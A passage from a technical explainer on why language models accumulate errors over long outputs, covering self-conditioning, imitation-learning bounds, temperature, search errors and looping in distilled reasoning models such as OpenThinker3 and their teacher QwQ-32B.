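The growing length of the context could have caused this, so Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of mistakes. When the history contained no mistakes, models with more than 200 billion parameters were still almost perfect at turn 100. The more mistakes the history contained, the less accurate they became. In this effect, called self-conditioning, a model's earlier output becomes part of its context and changes what it does next. Larger models performed better with long contexts but were still susceptible to self-conditioning.

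Self-conditioning requires mistakes in the context, but the model need not have made them. In ordinary use, the first mistakes usually come from the model's own learning errors. It is less clear whether making more mistakes in response is also a learning error. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this response follows from predicting the most likely continuation. A page of sums with many wrong answers probably comes from an unreliable source, so a model that had learned the training distribution well should predict more wrong answers. But such pages may be rare in the training text, and the model may have learned them badly.

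Qwen3 models that wrote out a chain of thought before each answer did not self-condition, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their chains did not refer back to the earlier answers, and the set-up removed the chains from previous turns. This result is compatible with reasoning models getting stuck in loops, since looping happens within a single chain, where all the earlier text is still in the context.

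Deleting the history also helped models that did not write out their reasoning. The remedy is riskier for an agent, a model that takes actions such as editing files. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) points out that the original experiments had no environment outside the text. An agent that has saved a file in the wrong folder, for example, may need the record of that mistake to find the file.

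### From one step to a thousand

Teacher forcing trains a model to continue real text, but in use the model continues text it generated itself. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. It would be harmless if the learned model q equalled the training distribution p in every context, because text sampled from q would then have the same distribution as the training text at any length. Errors can therefore accumulate only if q differs from p in some context.

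The simplest estimate of the damage assumes that every step has the same chance ε of an error, that errors are independent and that the model never corrects one. The probability of an output of T steps without any error is then:

(1 − ε)^T

If each step independently has a 0.1% chance of error, the chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error is 0.999^1000, or about 0.37. In 2023, the AI researcher Yann LeCun used this kind of calculation to argue that models which write one token at a time are doomed on long outputs.

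Sinha and colleagues use the same assumptions to argue, more hopefully, that an improvement that looks negligible on a single step can multiply the length of task a model can complete. If the error rate per step is ε, the chance of success falls to s after ln(s)/ln(1 − ε) steps. For a 50% chance of success, that is 69 steps at an error rate of 1%, 693 at 0.1% and about 6,930 at 0.01%. In 2025, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. Under the formula, that corresponds to about one error in 10,000 steps.

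### When one error leads to many

The formula gives only the chance that an output contains no errors. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, asked how much damage follows an error. Imitation learning trains a program to act by copying a teacher's demonstrations, such as a person steering a car. Their bound is:

J(student) ≤ J(teacher) + T²ε

J is the expected total cost over T steps, where each step costs between 0 and 1. The error rate ε is how often the student acts differently from the teacher in situations the teacher reaches. Over T steps, the student makes about Tε errors. Each error can lead it into a situation the teacher never reached, and it may then get every remaining step wrong, adding as much as T to J. Multiplying the number of errors by T gives T²ε.

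Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, note that the bound is tight, citing an example by Kääriäinen. His formula for the number of mistakes also describes a program that repeatedly copies a single binary digit and flips it with probability ε at each step. After one flip, the program copies the wrong digit until another flip restores the right one. At ε = 0.001, the expected number of mistakes in 100 steps is 0.1 if the program is always given the correct digit. If it copies its own output, the expected number is 4.7 in 100 steps and 17.7 in 200, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the number of mistakes.

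The extra cost grows more slowly if mistakes are recoverable. Suppose a wrong action adds at most u to the total cost when the teacher takes over afterwards. Ross and colleagues show that the extra cost is then at most uTε, which grows only in proportion to T if u stays the same. But ε is now the student's error rate in the situations the student itself reaches, and a low loss on the teacher's examples doesn't guarantee that this rate is low.

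### Conditions for avoiding the quadratic bound

The quadratic bound depends on how the student learns as well as on how mistakes spread. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analysed students that minimise the same logarithmic loss as language models. For a teacher that always acts the same way in the same situation, they prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the student's expected reward falls short of the teacher's by at most:

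8R · ln(2|Π|/δ) / n

Here n is the number of complete demonstrations, |Π| is the number of candidate models, and R is the largest total reward possible. The output length T does not appear in the formula, but R can depend on it. If only the final answer earns a point, R is 1 for any length. If every step can earn a point, R equals T and the shortfall grows in proportion to T, not T².

The proof is about whole outputs rather than single steps. The teacher and student take the same actions until they first disagree, so the chance that they disagree anywhere is the same whether we follow the teacher's path or the student's. An output with a disagreement can lose at most R, however many more errors follow. The quadratic bound instead counts the errors at each step and allows a loss of up to T for each one.

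A teacher that acts at random, as QwQ-32B does when it samples its answers, is harder to copy. The table shows how the number of demonstrations needed to guarantee a fixed shortfall grows in Foster and colleagues' analysis, ignoring logarithmic factors.

| Teacher | One point for the final result | Up to one point per step |
|---|---|---|
| Always acts the same way | No growth with T | In proportion to T |
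| Acts at random | No growth with T | In proportion to T² |

The T² in the last cell is unavoidable in general, but it falls to T if no single action changes the total reward by much.

These results depend on three other conditions. The student has to use the same parameters at every step, as transformers do, because otherwise the number of candidate models would grow with T. The candidates have to include the teacher, so there is no approximation error. The student also has to be the candidate with the lowest training loss, so there is no optimization error. The guarantee therefore covers only estimation error, and would not apply to the image classifier that failed to match an identical teacher because training missed the best solution.

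Without the first condition, the loss can again depend on length. Foster and colleagues show that if even the best candidate disagrees with the teacher at a small share of steps, the simplest form of imitation learning can have a loss proportional to R times T. Requiring the best candidate to match whole outputs more closely removes the factor of T again.

They also tested students with the same architecture as their teachers. In a simulated walking task and an Atari game, longer runs did not make the student noticeably worse relative to its teacher. The student did get worse with length when a transformer had to close a sequence of brackets in the right order. They attribute this to the task itself, because longer sequences needed a more complex teacher. Long mathematical solutions may be more like the bracket task than the walking task, since later steps often depend on many earlier ones.

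### Unequal and dependent errors

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, reject the assumption that all tokens are equally risky. They cite measurements in which only about 9% of tokens in ordinary text depended strongly on distant context. They call these key tokens and propose that the probability of a correct output is roughly:

(1 − e_key)^k · (1 − e_non)^(n−k)

Here n is the number of tokens, k is the number of key tokens, and e_key and e_non are the error rates for key and non-key tokens.

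Splitting the tokens into two groups does little by itself to change the chance of a correct output. Suppose that 90 of 1,000 tokens are key, each with an error rate of 1%, and the others are always right. The chance of a correct output is 0.40. Spreading the same number of expected errors evenly over all 1,000 tokens gives 0.41. If key tokens remain 9% of the text, the chance still falls exponentially with length, to about 0.0001 at 10,000 tokens. It would stay at 0.40 only if the number of key tokens stopped at 90. Arbuzov and colleagues think that the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the length of the output and may level off. However, they describe their model as a synthesis of other research, and nobody has measured its three quantities together on one benchmark.

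At the same average error rate, a model can produce more flawless outputs if its errors cluster. Suppose a model averages one error per 1,000 steps. If its errors are independent, about 37% of 1,000-step outputs contain none. If they come in bursts of ten, a burst starts only about once in 10,000 steps, and about 90% of outputs contain no errors, but the flawed outputs have many more errors each. Self-conditioning and looping both cause such clustering, so the average error rate is a poor guide to how often a model will finish a long task.

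The error rate can also differ between parts of the same task, so a single value of ε may not describe the whole task. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) scored three abilities separately. As the task got longer, models made more errors in recognising duplicates, but their rate of local processing errors stayed about the same and they made no errors in keeping a count. When the researchers inserted irrelevant text before each step, the models failed at counting in every run.

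Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, question whether an error at one step has a single cause. They argue that small inaccuracies in attention accumulate until they cross a threshold and change the predicted token. Their formula for accuracy has two parameters, the basic level of noise and the number of plausible wrong tokens. It closely matched the results of Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek-R1 on many repetitive tasks such as arithmetic, although some results deviated from it.

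### Whether models correct their mistakes

The simple formula also assumes that any error ruins the output. Under Majumdar's less strict definition, a mistake counts as drift only once the model has committed to a meaning from which it cannot return to the intended one. A false start in a proof would not count if the model later abandoned it. The student working on eight-digit numbers eventually got past its contradiction but soon fell into another loop.

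A model that can recover from a mistake may still not do so. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) found that agents fail on long tasks because they rarely catch and reverse a single early mistake, not because they make more mistakes than on short tasks. The study covered three kinds of work in which people already use such agents, so the pattern may not hold elsewhere.

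Having a model reread its own work may not help much either. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, reports that self-correction without outside feedback does not reliably make reasoning more accurate and can make it worse. One hypothesis in the survey is that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors, which are harder for them to find. Outside feedback, such as a failed software test, can reveal an error that the model would otherwise keep building on.

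## What temperature and search can change

Developers can change how a program picks tokens without retraining the model. If a different decoding rule turns a bad output into a good one, the original rule was at least partly responsible. But the model's probabilities stay the same, so any learning error remains and may cause another problem, such as a much longer output.

### How temperature changes the probabilities

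To apply a temperature T, the program divides the score of every token by T before the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, state the rule in terms of scores. In terms of the original probabilities q, it becomes:

q_T(i) = q(i)^(1/T) / Σ_j q(j)^(1/T)

The denominator sums the same quantity over every token j, so the new probabilities sum to 1. The formula raises the ratio between any two probabilities to the power 1/T. A token twice as likely as another at temperature 1 is four times as likely at 0.5 and 32 times as likely at 0.2. The ranking of tokens by probability never changes, and equally likely tokens stay equally likely.

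On the star graph, the student that cannot tell five arms apart gives each arm a probability of 0.14 and the jump back to the start 0.3, as Proposition 3.1 predicts. A perfect copy of its teacher would give the correct arm 0.7.

| Temperature | Student: jump back | Student: correct arm | Student: average visits to the root before entering an arm | Perfect copy: correct arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
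| 1 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 1.4 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 1.9 | 0.84 |
| 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 10 | 0.99 |

A low temperature makes the most likely action even more likely, which helps the perfect copy but keeps the student stuck at the root. The student leaves the root much sooner at a temperature of 1 than at 0.2, but it still picks the right arm a fifth of the time, because the five arms are equally likely at every temperature.

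The trained transformer behaved much like the example. At a temperature of 0.2, the example implies an average of nine returns to the start and 20% accuracy. Pipis and colleagues measured 6.16 returns and 19.83% accuracy. The lower number of returns fits their finding that the network's probability of jumping back gradually fell over successive visits. Under greedy decoding, accuracy was 5.48%, counting walks that ran out of tokens as failures. Higher temperatures raised it to about 20% at most.

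### Large and small errors

Raising the temperature improves accuracy more when the training walks sometimes explore wrong arms, because the student learns to come back and try again. In that version of the task, accuracy rose from almost zero under greedy decoding to 72.25% at temperature 1, while the teacher reaches the goal almost every time within the same token limit. The student's average walk was also 67.4 tokens long, 2.74 times a perfect learner's 24.6.

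The probabilities at the root account for the extra length. The teacher enters the correct arm on half of its visits to the root, while a student that gives every arm a probability of 0.14 does so on only 14%. Both then have a 34% chance of reaching the goal before another jump back. Without a token limit, the student would need about 87 moves on average, and a perfect copy of the teacher would need about 24. The measured walks are shorter than 87 moves at least partly because the limit cuts off the slowest ones.

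Small errors are much easier to deal with. In the task with five equally good arms, suppose the student gives one arm a probability of 0.25 and the others 0.1875 each. Even at temperature 0.2, the favoured arm's probability is only 0.51, so the student soon tries another. In the experiment, the model's walks at temperature 1 were almost as long as its teacher's, averaging 29.56 tokens against 29.92. The ten-arm task, which combines a hard choice with persistent errors, falls in between. Its accuracy rose from 15.0% under greedy decoding to 79.8% at temperature 1.

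Pipis and colleagues conclude that temperature is a reasonable fix for small errors but only a stopgap for large ones. Very high temperatures also cause new mistakes. On the graph with exploration, accuracy eventually fell slightly, partly because the model sometimes moved to a node not connected to its current one.

They also tried two temperatures on loops from real OpenThinker3-1.5B solutions. One problem pairs the letters A to L at random to make six two-letter words, each in alphabetical order, and asks how likely it is that the alphabetically last word contains G. A solver has to notice that if it does, no word can consist of two letters from H to L. Instead, the model kept repeating that each word has its letters in alphabetical order. Two more loops came from its solution to the problem about eight-digit numbers.

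The table shows how many of 50 continuations made progress, according to GPT-5, when the student or its teacher continued from three points in these solutions:

| Where the continuation began | Student at 0.7 | Student at 1.0 | Teacher at 0.7 | Teacher at 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter pairs, at the start of the final loop | 1 | 8 | 34 | 32 |
| Eight-digit numbers, at the first contradiction | 19 | 21 | 50 | 48 |
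| Eight-digit numbers, inside the final loop | 10 | 27 | 34 | 42 |

The higher temperature helped the student most inside the final loop. By then it had found the three combinations of digits it needed and only had to stop rechecking them. At the first contradiction, where it had to find its mistake, the temperature made almost no difference. These cases come from only two problems, so they illustrate the pattern but don't establish it.

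### Search errors and model errors

Temperature works on one token at a time, but a program can also search for the whole output with the highest probability. Greedy decoding often misses that output, because a slightly less likely first token may lead to much more likely ones later. Beam search is more thorough because it keeps a fixed number of partial outputs, such as ten, and extends them in parallel.

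When a program produces a bad output, we can compare the model's score for it with the score for a good one. If the good output scores higher, the program failed to find it, which is a search error. If the bad output scores higher, this is a model error, and a better search would not have helped. Both terms are common in machine translation research, and the survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) reports that translation systems make both kinds of error.

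Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) completely removed search errors in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*. They found a model's highest-scoring German translation for each of 2,169 English sentences. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more possible 20-token translations than atoms in the observable universe, so the program could not try them all. But each added token lowers a partial translation's probability, so the program could abandon any that already scored below the best complete translation found so far.

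The table gives BLEU scores, which measure overlap with a human translation. Here a search error means the program missed the model's highest-scoring translation, whether or not that translation was good.

| Search method | BLEU score | Search errors | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam search, ten partial outputs | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact search | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

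When the search always found the model's most probable translation, that translation was empty for more than half of the sentences. A translation's probability is the product of its token probabilities, which favours short outputs. If each token in a 20-token translation has a probability of 0.7, the whole translation has a probability of about 0.0008, so an empty translation with a probability of 0.001 ranks higher.

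When Stahlberg and Byrne required translations to be more than a quarter as long as the source sentence, many were still less than half as long. A larger and better model gave the empty translation the highest probability for 25.8% of sentences. The ordinary programs translated well only because their poor search missed these outputs.

In *Symbolic Brittleness in Sequence Models*, Welleck, West and colleagues (2021) compared scores in the same way for a transformer that solves integrals. Integration suits the test because a program can check any answer by differentiating it. The transformer did well on standard test problems but was unreliable on simple variations. For example, it integrated 26x⁴² correctly but not 88x⁴².

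On integration problems like those in its training data, the known correct answer scored below the model's first choice in 91.6% of failures, so perfect search would not have fixed them. When all of the top ten answers were wrong, the correct answer scored below the tenth in 65.2% of cases. These figures may be somewhat too high, because an integral can have several correct forms and the test used only one.

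Checking more answers can make up for some model errors. On simple exponential functions, the failure rate fell from about 30% with one candidate to about 3% with 500. Many of the correct answers ranked near the bottom of the candidate list, with tiny probabilities. On sums of three powers of x, checking 50 candidates instead of one lowered the failure rate only from 99.5% to 91.3%. Welleck and colleagues describe this as covering up the model's deficiencies with search. Such a search also requires a reliable way to check answers, which most writing tasks lack.

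Both studies used models that are small by today's standards, so their percentages do not carry over to current models. Comparing scores requires access to the probability the model assigns to an output the tester chooses. A tester who can see only the model's answers can get some of the same information by asking the same question repeatedly.

In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) tested whether seven recent models gave consistent probabilities. He asked each model for the probability of an event, such as a factory closing. He also asked for the probability of each possible case, such as a news source being careful or careless, and the probability of the event in each case. Combining these answers should give the same probability as the direct question. For some items, he repeated the questions in three wordings to see which discrepancies persisted.

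GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average discrepancy, 0.26 on a log-odds scale. Most of GLM 5.3's discrepancy varied with the wording. Its persistent part was an estimated 0.11, compared with 0.28 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Averaging several answers should therefore help GLM 5.3 more, although the uncertainty ranges for the two models overlap. More sampling will not remove a persistent discrepancy, but that does not prove it is a learning error, because Potash did not compare the models with their training distributions.

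### When the most probable output is a poor guide

Comparing scores shows where an error comes from only if a good output should score highest. That assumption is reasonable for a multiplication problem, which has one right answer, but not for text that could continue in many ways.

Suppose a source writes random letters, choosing A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. The most probable sequence of 100 letters is 100 As, but its probability is only about 3 in 10¹⁶, and a typical sequence has about 70 As. Greedy decoding from a perfect model of this source would still produce 100 As, just as it always produced "Monday" in the office notices example.

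Eikema and Aziz (2020) make this argument about translation in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, where MAP decoding means searching for the single most probable output. They trained models to translate between English and each of German, Sinhala and Nepali, and drew random samples from the models. The samples generally resembled human translations in length and word patterns more closely than beam search outputs did.

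The empty translation was rare in these samples. Depending on the language pair, it appeared at least once in 1,000 samples for between 7.2% and 29.1% of held-out sentences, and then only about once. A probability of one in a thousand can still make it the most probable output, because the models spread the rest of the probability over so many different translations.

Eikema and Aziz recommend choosing an output that is similar to many others. Their version of this method, called minimum Bayes risk decoding, draws 30 samples and picks the one with the highest average similarity to the whole set. An empty translation does badly because it has nothing in common with the other samples. On an automatic measure of quality, the method beat beam search on average for Sinhala and Nepali but did worse for German.

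Their results are a good reason not to judge a model by its most probable output alone. They do not prove that the model has learned its training distribution well, since a model can match average lengths and word counts and still be wrong about particular sentences. If the training data contained no blank translations, even a one-in-a-thousand probability of an empty output is a small learning error, which exact search turns into a large failure. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) also treats the most probable output as a poor basis for judging a model, but examines what causes that output to be bad.

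The same question arises in conversation. *Investigating Label Bias in Beam Search for Open-ended Text Generation* (Wang, Liu and Liu, 2020) found that a dialogue model scored beam search replies higher than human replies, and concluded that the model was at fault. In another test, the model ranked the real reply against 50 stock lines, such as "What do you do for a living?", chosen without regard to the conversation. The real reply came 44.7th on average, well below the middle of the list.

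But a perfect model could also do badly on this test, because many people write the same stock question word for word, while a specific reply is one of thousands of possibilities. Wang and colleagues improved the average rank to 35.1 by training the model to prefer the real reply over alternatives. This training makes the model more useful, but the improvement doesn't show whether the original model had mislearned its training distribution.

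Sampling can reveal learning errors that don't appear with greedy decoding. Holtzman and colleagues gave GPT-2 Large, released in 2019, the opening of a news story about unicorns. With beam search, it repeatedly wrote the name of a Mexican university. When they sampled from its full distribution, it wrote nonsense about cattle and lunch. They attribute the nonsense to an "unreliable tail" of tens of thousands of unlikely tokens that together get too much probability. If the excess is 1% of the total probability at each step, a 200-token passage has an 87% chance of including at least one token that should not be there.

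Their remedy, nucleus sampling, samples only from the most likely tokens, up to a chosen share of the total probability. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) gives a theoretical reason why removing unlikely tokens works. In a simplified version, suppose that a model never overstates a token's probability by more than 0.001. Any token it gives a probability above 0.001 must then be possible under the training distribution. Discarding all other tokens keeps impossible ones out of the output, but it also removes some rare tokens that people use.

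The teacher, QwQ-32B, rarely loops under greedy decoding, so a general weakness of most probable outputs cannot explain the students' extra loops. A perfect copy of the teacher would rank the same token first at each step, whatever temperature the teacher used to write its answers, unless later filtering changed the ranking.

### Temperature settings in 2026

Pipis and colleagues note that most providers recommend a temperature high enough to avoid loops, citing the pages for DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. Potash reports that users cannot control the temperature of most reasoning models.

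Some of Anthropic's Claude models do not let users set the temperature. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, lists temperature as a setting that Claude Opus 4.7 ignores. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* reports the same for Claude Sonnet 5, and LiteLLM's *Day 0 Support* describes the setting as unsupported on Claude Opus 5. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, developers using that model can choose an effort level, which controls how deeply it thinks. Users who cannot set the temperature to 0 cannot repeat the greedy decoding experiments that much of the research on looping relies on.

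Google's advice on temperature varies. Its AI Studio recommends the default of 1.0 for Gemini 3 and warns that lower values may affect reasoning, but sample code for Gemini 3.5 Flash in Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* sets the temperature to 0. In *Gemini 3.1 pro preview & temperature setting tooltip*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user quotes the AI Studio advice and disputes it, complaining that the model makes unwanted changes to code at 1.0. DeepSeek's undated guide *The Temperature Parameter* recommends 0 for coding and mathematics, despite the risk of loops at low temperatures.

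People who run open-weight models on their own computers can still choose how to decode. *Agentic LLM Inference Parameters Reference for Qwen 3.6 and Gemma 4* collects the developers' recommended settings for two recent model families. In *Gemma4*, another post on Google's forum, a user reports that Gemma 4 almost always loops in its reasoning, whichever coding agent it runs in. The user hesitates to raise the repetition penalty, which makes tokens less likely once they have appeared, for fear of lowering output quality. The concern is reasonable, since programs have to repeat variable names.

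## Diagnosing a learning error from behaviour

When a model loops, the cause could be the decoding rule, the training data, limited capacity or a training run that missed a better solution. To narrow this down, Pipis and colleagues measured how often nine reasoning models loop, and had a student model and its teacher continue the same unfinished solutions.

### Nine models on competition problems

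Four of the nine models, three sizes of Qwen and one Llama, learned from text written by DeepSeek-R1. The others were the two OpenThinker3 students (1.5 and 7 billion parameters), their teacher QwQ-32B, and two versions of Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning. Each model answered the 60 problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME 20 times at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1, for a total of 7,200 answers per model.

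An answer counted as looping if the same sequence of 30 tokens appeared in it at least 20 times. A 100-token passage that repeats word for word meets this test after about 1,900 tokens. Answers were limited to 30,000 tokens, so a repeating passage longer than about 1,600 tokens could never meet it. The test also misses loops in which a model repeats the same argument in new words, so the rates probably understate how often models loop.

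The table gives the share of greedy answers that looped under this definition, a stricter one and a looser one.

| Model | 30 tokens, 20 times (main definition) | 30 tokens, 60 times | 10 tokens, 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled Qwen, 1.5B | 76% | 72% | 89% |
| R1-distilled Qwen, 7B | 49% | 41% | 74% |
| R1-distilled Qwen, 32B | 37% | 22% | 64% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 30% | 27% | 84% |
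| OpenThinker3-7B | 10% | 9% | 72% |
| QwQ-32B (teacher of OpenThinker3) | 4% | 3% | 49% |
| R1-distilled Llama, 8B | 54% | 41% | – |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 43% | 41% | – |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 45% | 42% | – |

The loosest definition is too broad. The researchers read the extra answers it flagged, and nearly all were false alarms, such as solutions that kept using the same algebraic expression. Under all three definitions, the smaller models in each family loop more than the larger ones, and the students loop more than QwQ-32B.

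The 20 greedy answers to a problem are nearly identical, because they differ only when tiny variations in the computer's arithmetic change which of two almost equally likely tokens is chosen. At temperature 0, the study therefore effectively has closer to 60 observations per model than 1,200. Counted that way, the gap between OpenThinker3-1.5B and its teacher is still about four times its standard error. The gap between OpenThinker3-7B and the teacher is only about 1.3 times its standard error, so chance could explain it.

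Pipis and colleagues repeated the measurement for the Qwen and OpenThinker3 families on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 very difficult questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Smaller models again looped more, and students looped more than their teacher, so the pattern is not limited to competition mathematics.

### Hard problems and an exception

The researchers also ranked the problems for each model by how often it solved them at a temperature of 0.8. They then compared how often the model looped under greedy decoding on the 20 hardest and the 20 easiest problems. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of its answers to the hard problems and 13% to the easy ones. Most of the other models had a similar gap, as we would expect if loops begin at steps the model has not learned.

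This evidence has two weaknesses. A model that still loops at 0.8 will fail the problem, so looping partly determines which problems count as hard. Hard problems also need longer answers, which give a loop more chances to start.

The Phi-4 models, by contrast, looped more on easy problems. They often found the answer, began to present it, and then endlessly repeated sentences like "We'll produce answer in plain text." They reached an answer more often on easy problems, so they also got stuck this way more often. A hard step in the mathematics therefore doesn't explain their loops.

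Pipis and colleagues note that the Phi-4 models learned from the output of OpenAI's o3-mini, whereas the other students learned from DeepSeek-R1 or QwQ-32B. They regard this difference as only a preliminary explanation. It is hard to test because OpenAI has not released o3-mini's parameters, so outside researchers cannot compare its token probabilities with those of its students.

### What the gap between student and teacher proves

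A perfect copy of QwQ-32B would loop in about 4% of its greedy answers. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30%, so its distribution must differ from QwQ-32B's, but we can't tell from these rates how large the difference is.

Suppose for a moment that the rates of 4% and 30% came from sampling at temperature 1. The divergence between the two models' distributions over whole answers would then have to be at least as large as the divergence between the two looping rates:

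0.04 · ln(0.04/0.30) + 0.96 · ln(0.96/0.70) ≈ 0.22 nats

A loss difference of about 0.2 nats over a 10,000-token answer averages only about 0.00002 nats per token. A large difference in behaviour can therefore come from a difference in the loss that nobody would notice.

Even this lower limit does not hold for greedy decoding, as the frequent loops on the graph with five equally good arms showed. A high looping rate under greedy decoding is therefore good evidence of a learning error, but not a reliable measure of its size.

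Behaviour at higher temperatures is better evidence of how large the learning errors are, because small errors have less effect there. Loops mostly disappeared in all the models as the temperature rose, but the OpenThinker3 students still wrote longer answers than QwQ-32B, so their errors are probably more than slight preferences among equally good steps. However, each model used its own default limits on which tokens it could sample, so only the greedy comparison used exactly the same decoding rule for every model.

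The gap also doesn't show what caused the error. QwQ-32B has about 21 times as many parameters as the smaller student, but the experiment with identical image classifiers showed that capacity need not be the reason.

Models of the same size looped at very different rates. With 7 billion parameters, OpenThinker3-7B looped in 10% of its answers and the R1-distilled Qwen model in 49%. At 32 billion parameters, the rates were 4% for QwQ-32B and 37% for the R1-distilled model. Size alone cannot explain these gaps, but the comparisons don't isolate another cause because the models differed in several ways. Guha and colleagues list 1.2 million training examples for OpenThinker3-7B and 800,000 for its R1-distilled counterpart, which also started from a different Qwen model and had a different teacher. DeepSeek-R1 was not among the nine models, so the comparison doesn't include its looping rate on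 these problems.

A teacher's looping rate also depends on the problems it is given. On LoopBench, a set of 700 problems that Duan and colleagues built to cause loops, QwQ-32B looped in 30% of its answers. With the same settings, it never looped on the 2025 AIME. A student of QwQ-32B that looped in 30% of its LoopBench answers might therefore be copying its teacher well.

Distillation does not always make looping worse. An eight-billion-parameter model distilled from a later version of DeepSeek-R1 looped on 15% of LoopBench, compared with 29% for Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model of the same size.

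### What the students' training set contained

The comparison assumes that the student's training text is a fair sample of what the teacher writes. This is partly true for OpenThinker3, because Guha and colleagues selected the questions by length or difficulty. For mathematics and science, they kept the questions to which GPT-4.1-mini gave the longest answers. For programming, they kept the ones that GPT-4o-mini rated hardest. The training set therefore favours problems that need long solutions, which should have prepared the students better for the AIME than a random selection.

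QwQ-32B then answered each question 16 times. The mathematics portion contains 850,000 examples, or about 53,000 questions. Suppose QwQ-32B uses a particular method of recovering from a mistake in 5% of its answers. The chance that none of the 16 answers to a question contains it is 0.95¹⁶, or 44%. Similar questions will supply many of the missing examples, but the student may still see few examples of an uncommon recovery. If it then gets stuck where the teacher would recover, the cause is estimation error.

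The final data set includes all the teacher's answers, right or wrong. This simplifies the comparison, because a filter would have changed the distribution that the students were copying. An earlier data set from the same project, OpenThoughts-114K, left out answers in mathematics and programming that failed an automatic check. A student that copied that distribution perfectly would probably loop less than its teacher, since an answer stuck in a loop rarely reaches a correct result.

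Because nothing was filtered out, any loops the teacher wrote also stayed in the training set. If the students only copied those loops at the teacher's rate, they would not loop more than the teacher. But on the star graph, a model with a learning error looped much more after 0.1% of its training examples were replaced with loops. In a set of 1.2 million examples, that would be 1,200. The data set is public, so anyone could count its loops with the same 30-token test.

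Truncated training examples can also make a model fail to stop. Guha and colleagues trained their larger runs with packing, which joins several short examples into one sequence, but their software did not split long examples. A cap on the length of the teacher's answers would be more harmful, because it would cut off the longest solutions before they reached a conclusion. The student would see few examples of how a very long attempt ends, so its failure to stop would partly reflect the data. Researchers should check for such a cap before they attribute long answers to a learning error.

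Finally, a student may keep some tendency to repeat from its earlier training. OpenThinker3-7B began as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model, and was then trained on the teacher's text in five passes. Pipis and colleagues found that some chat models, including Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, also loop on AIME problems. Repetition kept from earlier training would still be a learning error, because the student's distribution differs from the teacher's, but it would not have come from the teacher's text.

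### Continuing from the same text

Looping rates compare whole answers, in which an early difference between two models can change what they write afterwards. In a prefix test, researchers cut off the student's solution where it got stuck and have both models continue from the problem and this partial solution (the prefix). Because the context is the same, earlier choices cannot explain a difference in what the models write next.

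Pipis and colleagues used this test on OpenThinker3-1.5B's solutions to the letter-pair and eight-digit problems, at the three points already described. The table shows the outcomes of each model's five greedy continuations, beside GPT-5's counts for the 50 continuations that each model sampled at a temperature of 0.7.

| Starting point | Student, greedy | Teacher, greedy | What GPT-5 counted as success | Student, of 50 | Teacher, of 50 |
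|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter pairs, start of the final loop | All five looped | None looped | At least one key insight from a list | 1 | 34 |
| Eight-digit numbers, first contradiction | Repeated the mistake two or three times, fixed it, then looped later | All five reached the right answer | Fixing the wrong equation and continuing correctly | 19 | 50 |
| Eight-digit numbers, inside the final loop | All five looped | All five looped | Correctly counting the combinations for one last digit | 10 | 34 |

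The teacher's five greedy continuations on the letter problem came in two versions, one that reached the right answer and one that missed a case. A solution can avoid a loop and still be wrong, so researchers need to decide in advance whether they are testing for progress or correctness.

In the last row, the two models look equally stuck under greedy decoding, but sampling shows that the teacher is much more likely than the student to move on. At a temperature of 1.0 the difference is smaller, though still about 3.4 times its standard error. That standard error accounts only for random variation in sampling from one prefix. Three prefixes from two problems are too few to estimate how often the student fails in this way.

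If GPT-5, the judge, makes errors at the same rates for both models, those errors make the models look more alike. If it detects real progress with probability s and wrongly reports progress with probability f, the measured gap is (s − f) times the true gap. The judge could create a false gap only by treating the two models differently, for example by giving more credit to the teacher's clearer writing. A person could check for this by grading some of the continuations without knowing which model wrote them.

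A bigger concern is that all three starting points come from places where the student had already failed, so the test compares the student on its known failures with a teacher making a fresh attempt. A fairer test would also start from places where QwQ-32B got stuck and measure whether the student could continue.

The prefixes may also be unlike anything in the training set. QwQ-32B rarely restates the same fact dozens of times, so its answers contain few examples of how to continue after such repetition. The student may fail because it lacked suitable examples, while the much larger teacher copes better with unfamiliar text. A prefix test can therefore show that the prefix did not force the student to loop, but not whether the cause was missing examples, limited capacity or poor optimization.

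A more systematic method is to space the starting points evenly. In *When Does In-Context Search Help?*, Wolf, Wies and Shashua (2026) had the 1.5-billion-parameter R1-distilled Qwen model continue its own solutions from points about 1,000 tokens apart, and estimated how often it would reach the right answer from each point. This rate generally rose towards 100% in successful solutions, with some reversals, but stayed low and fluctuated in failed ones. Running the teacher from the same points would show where the two models begin to differ, often well before the text repeats.

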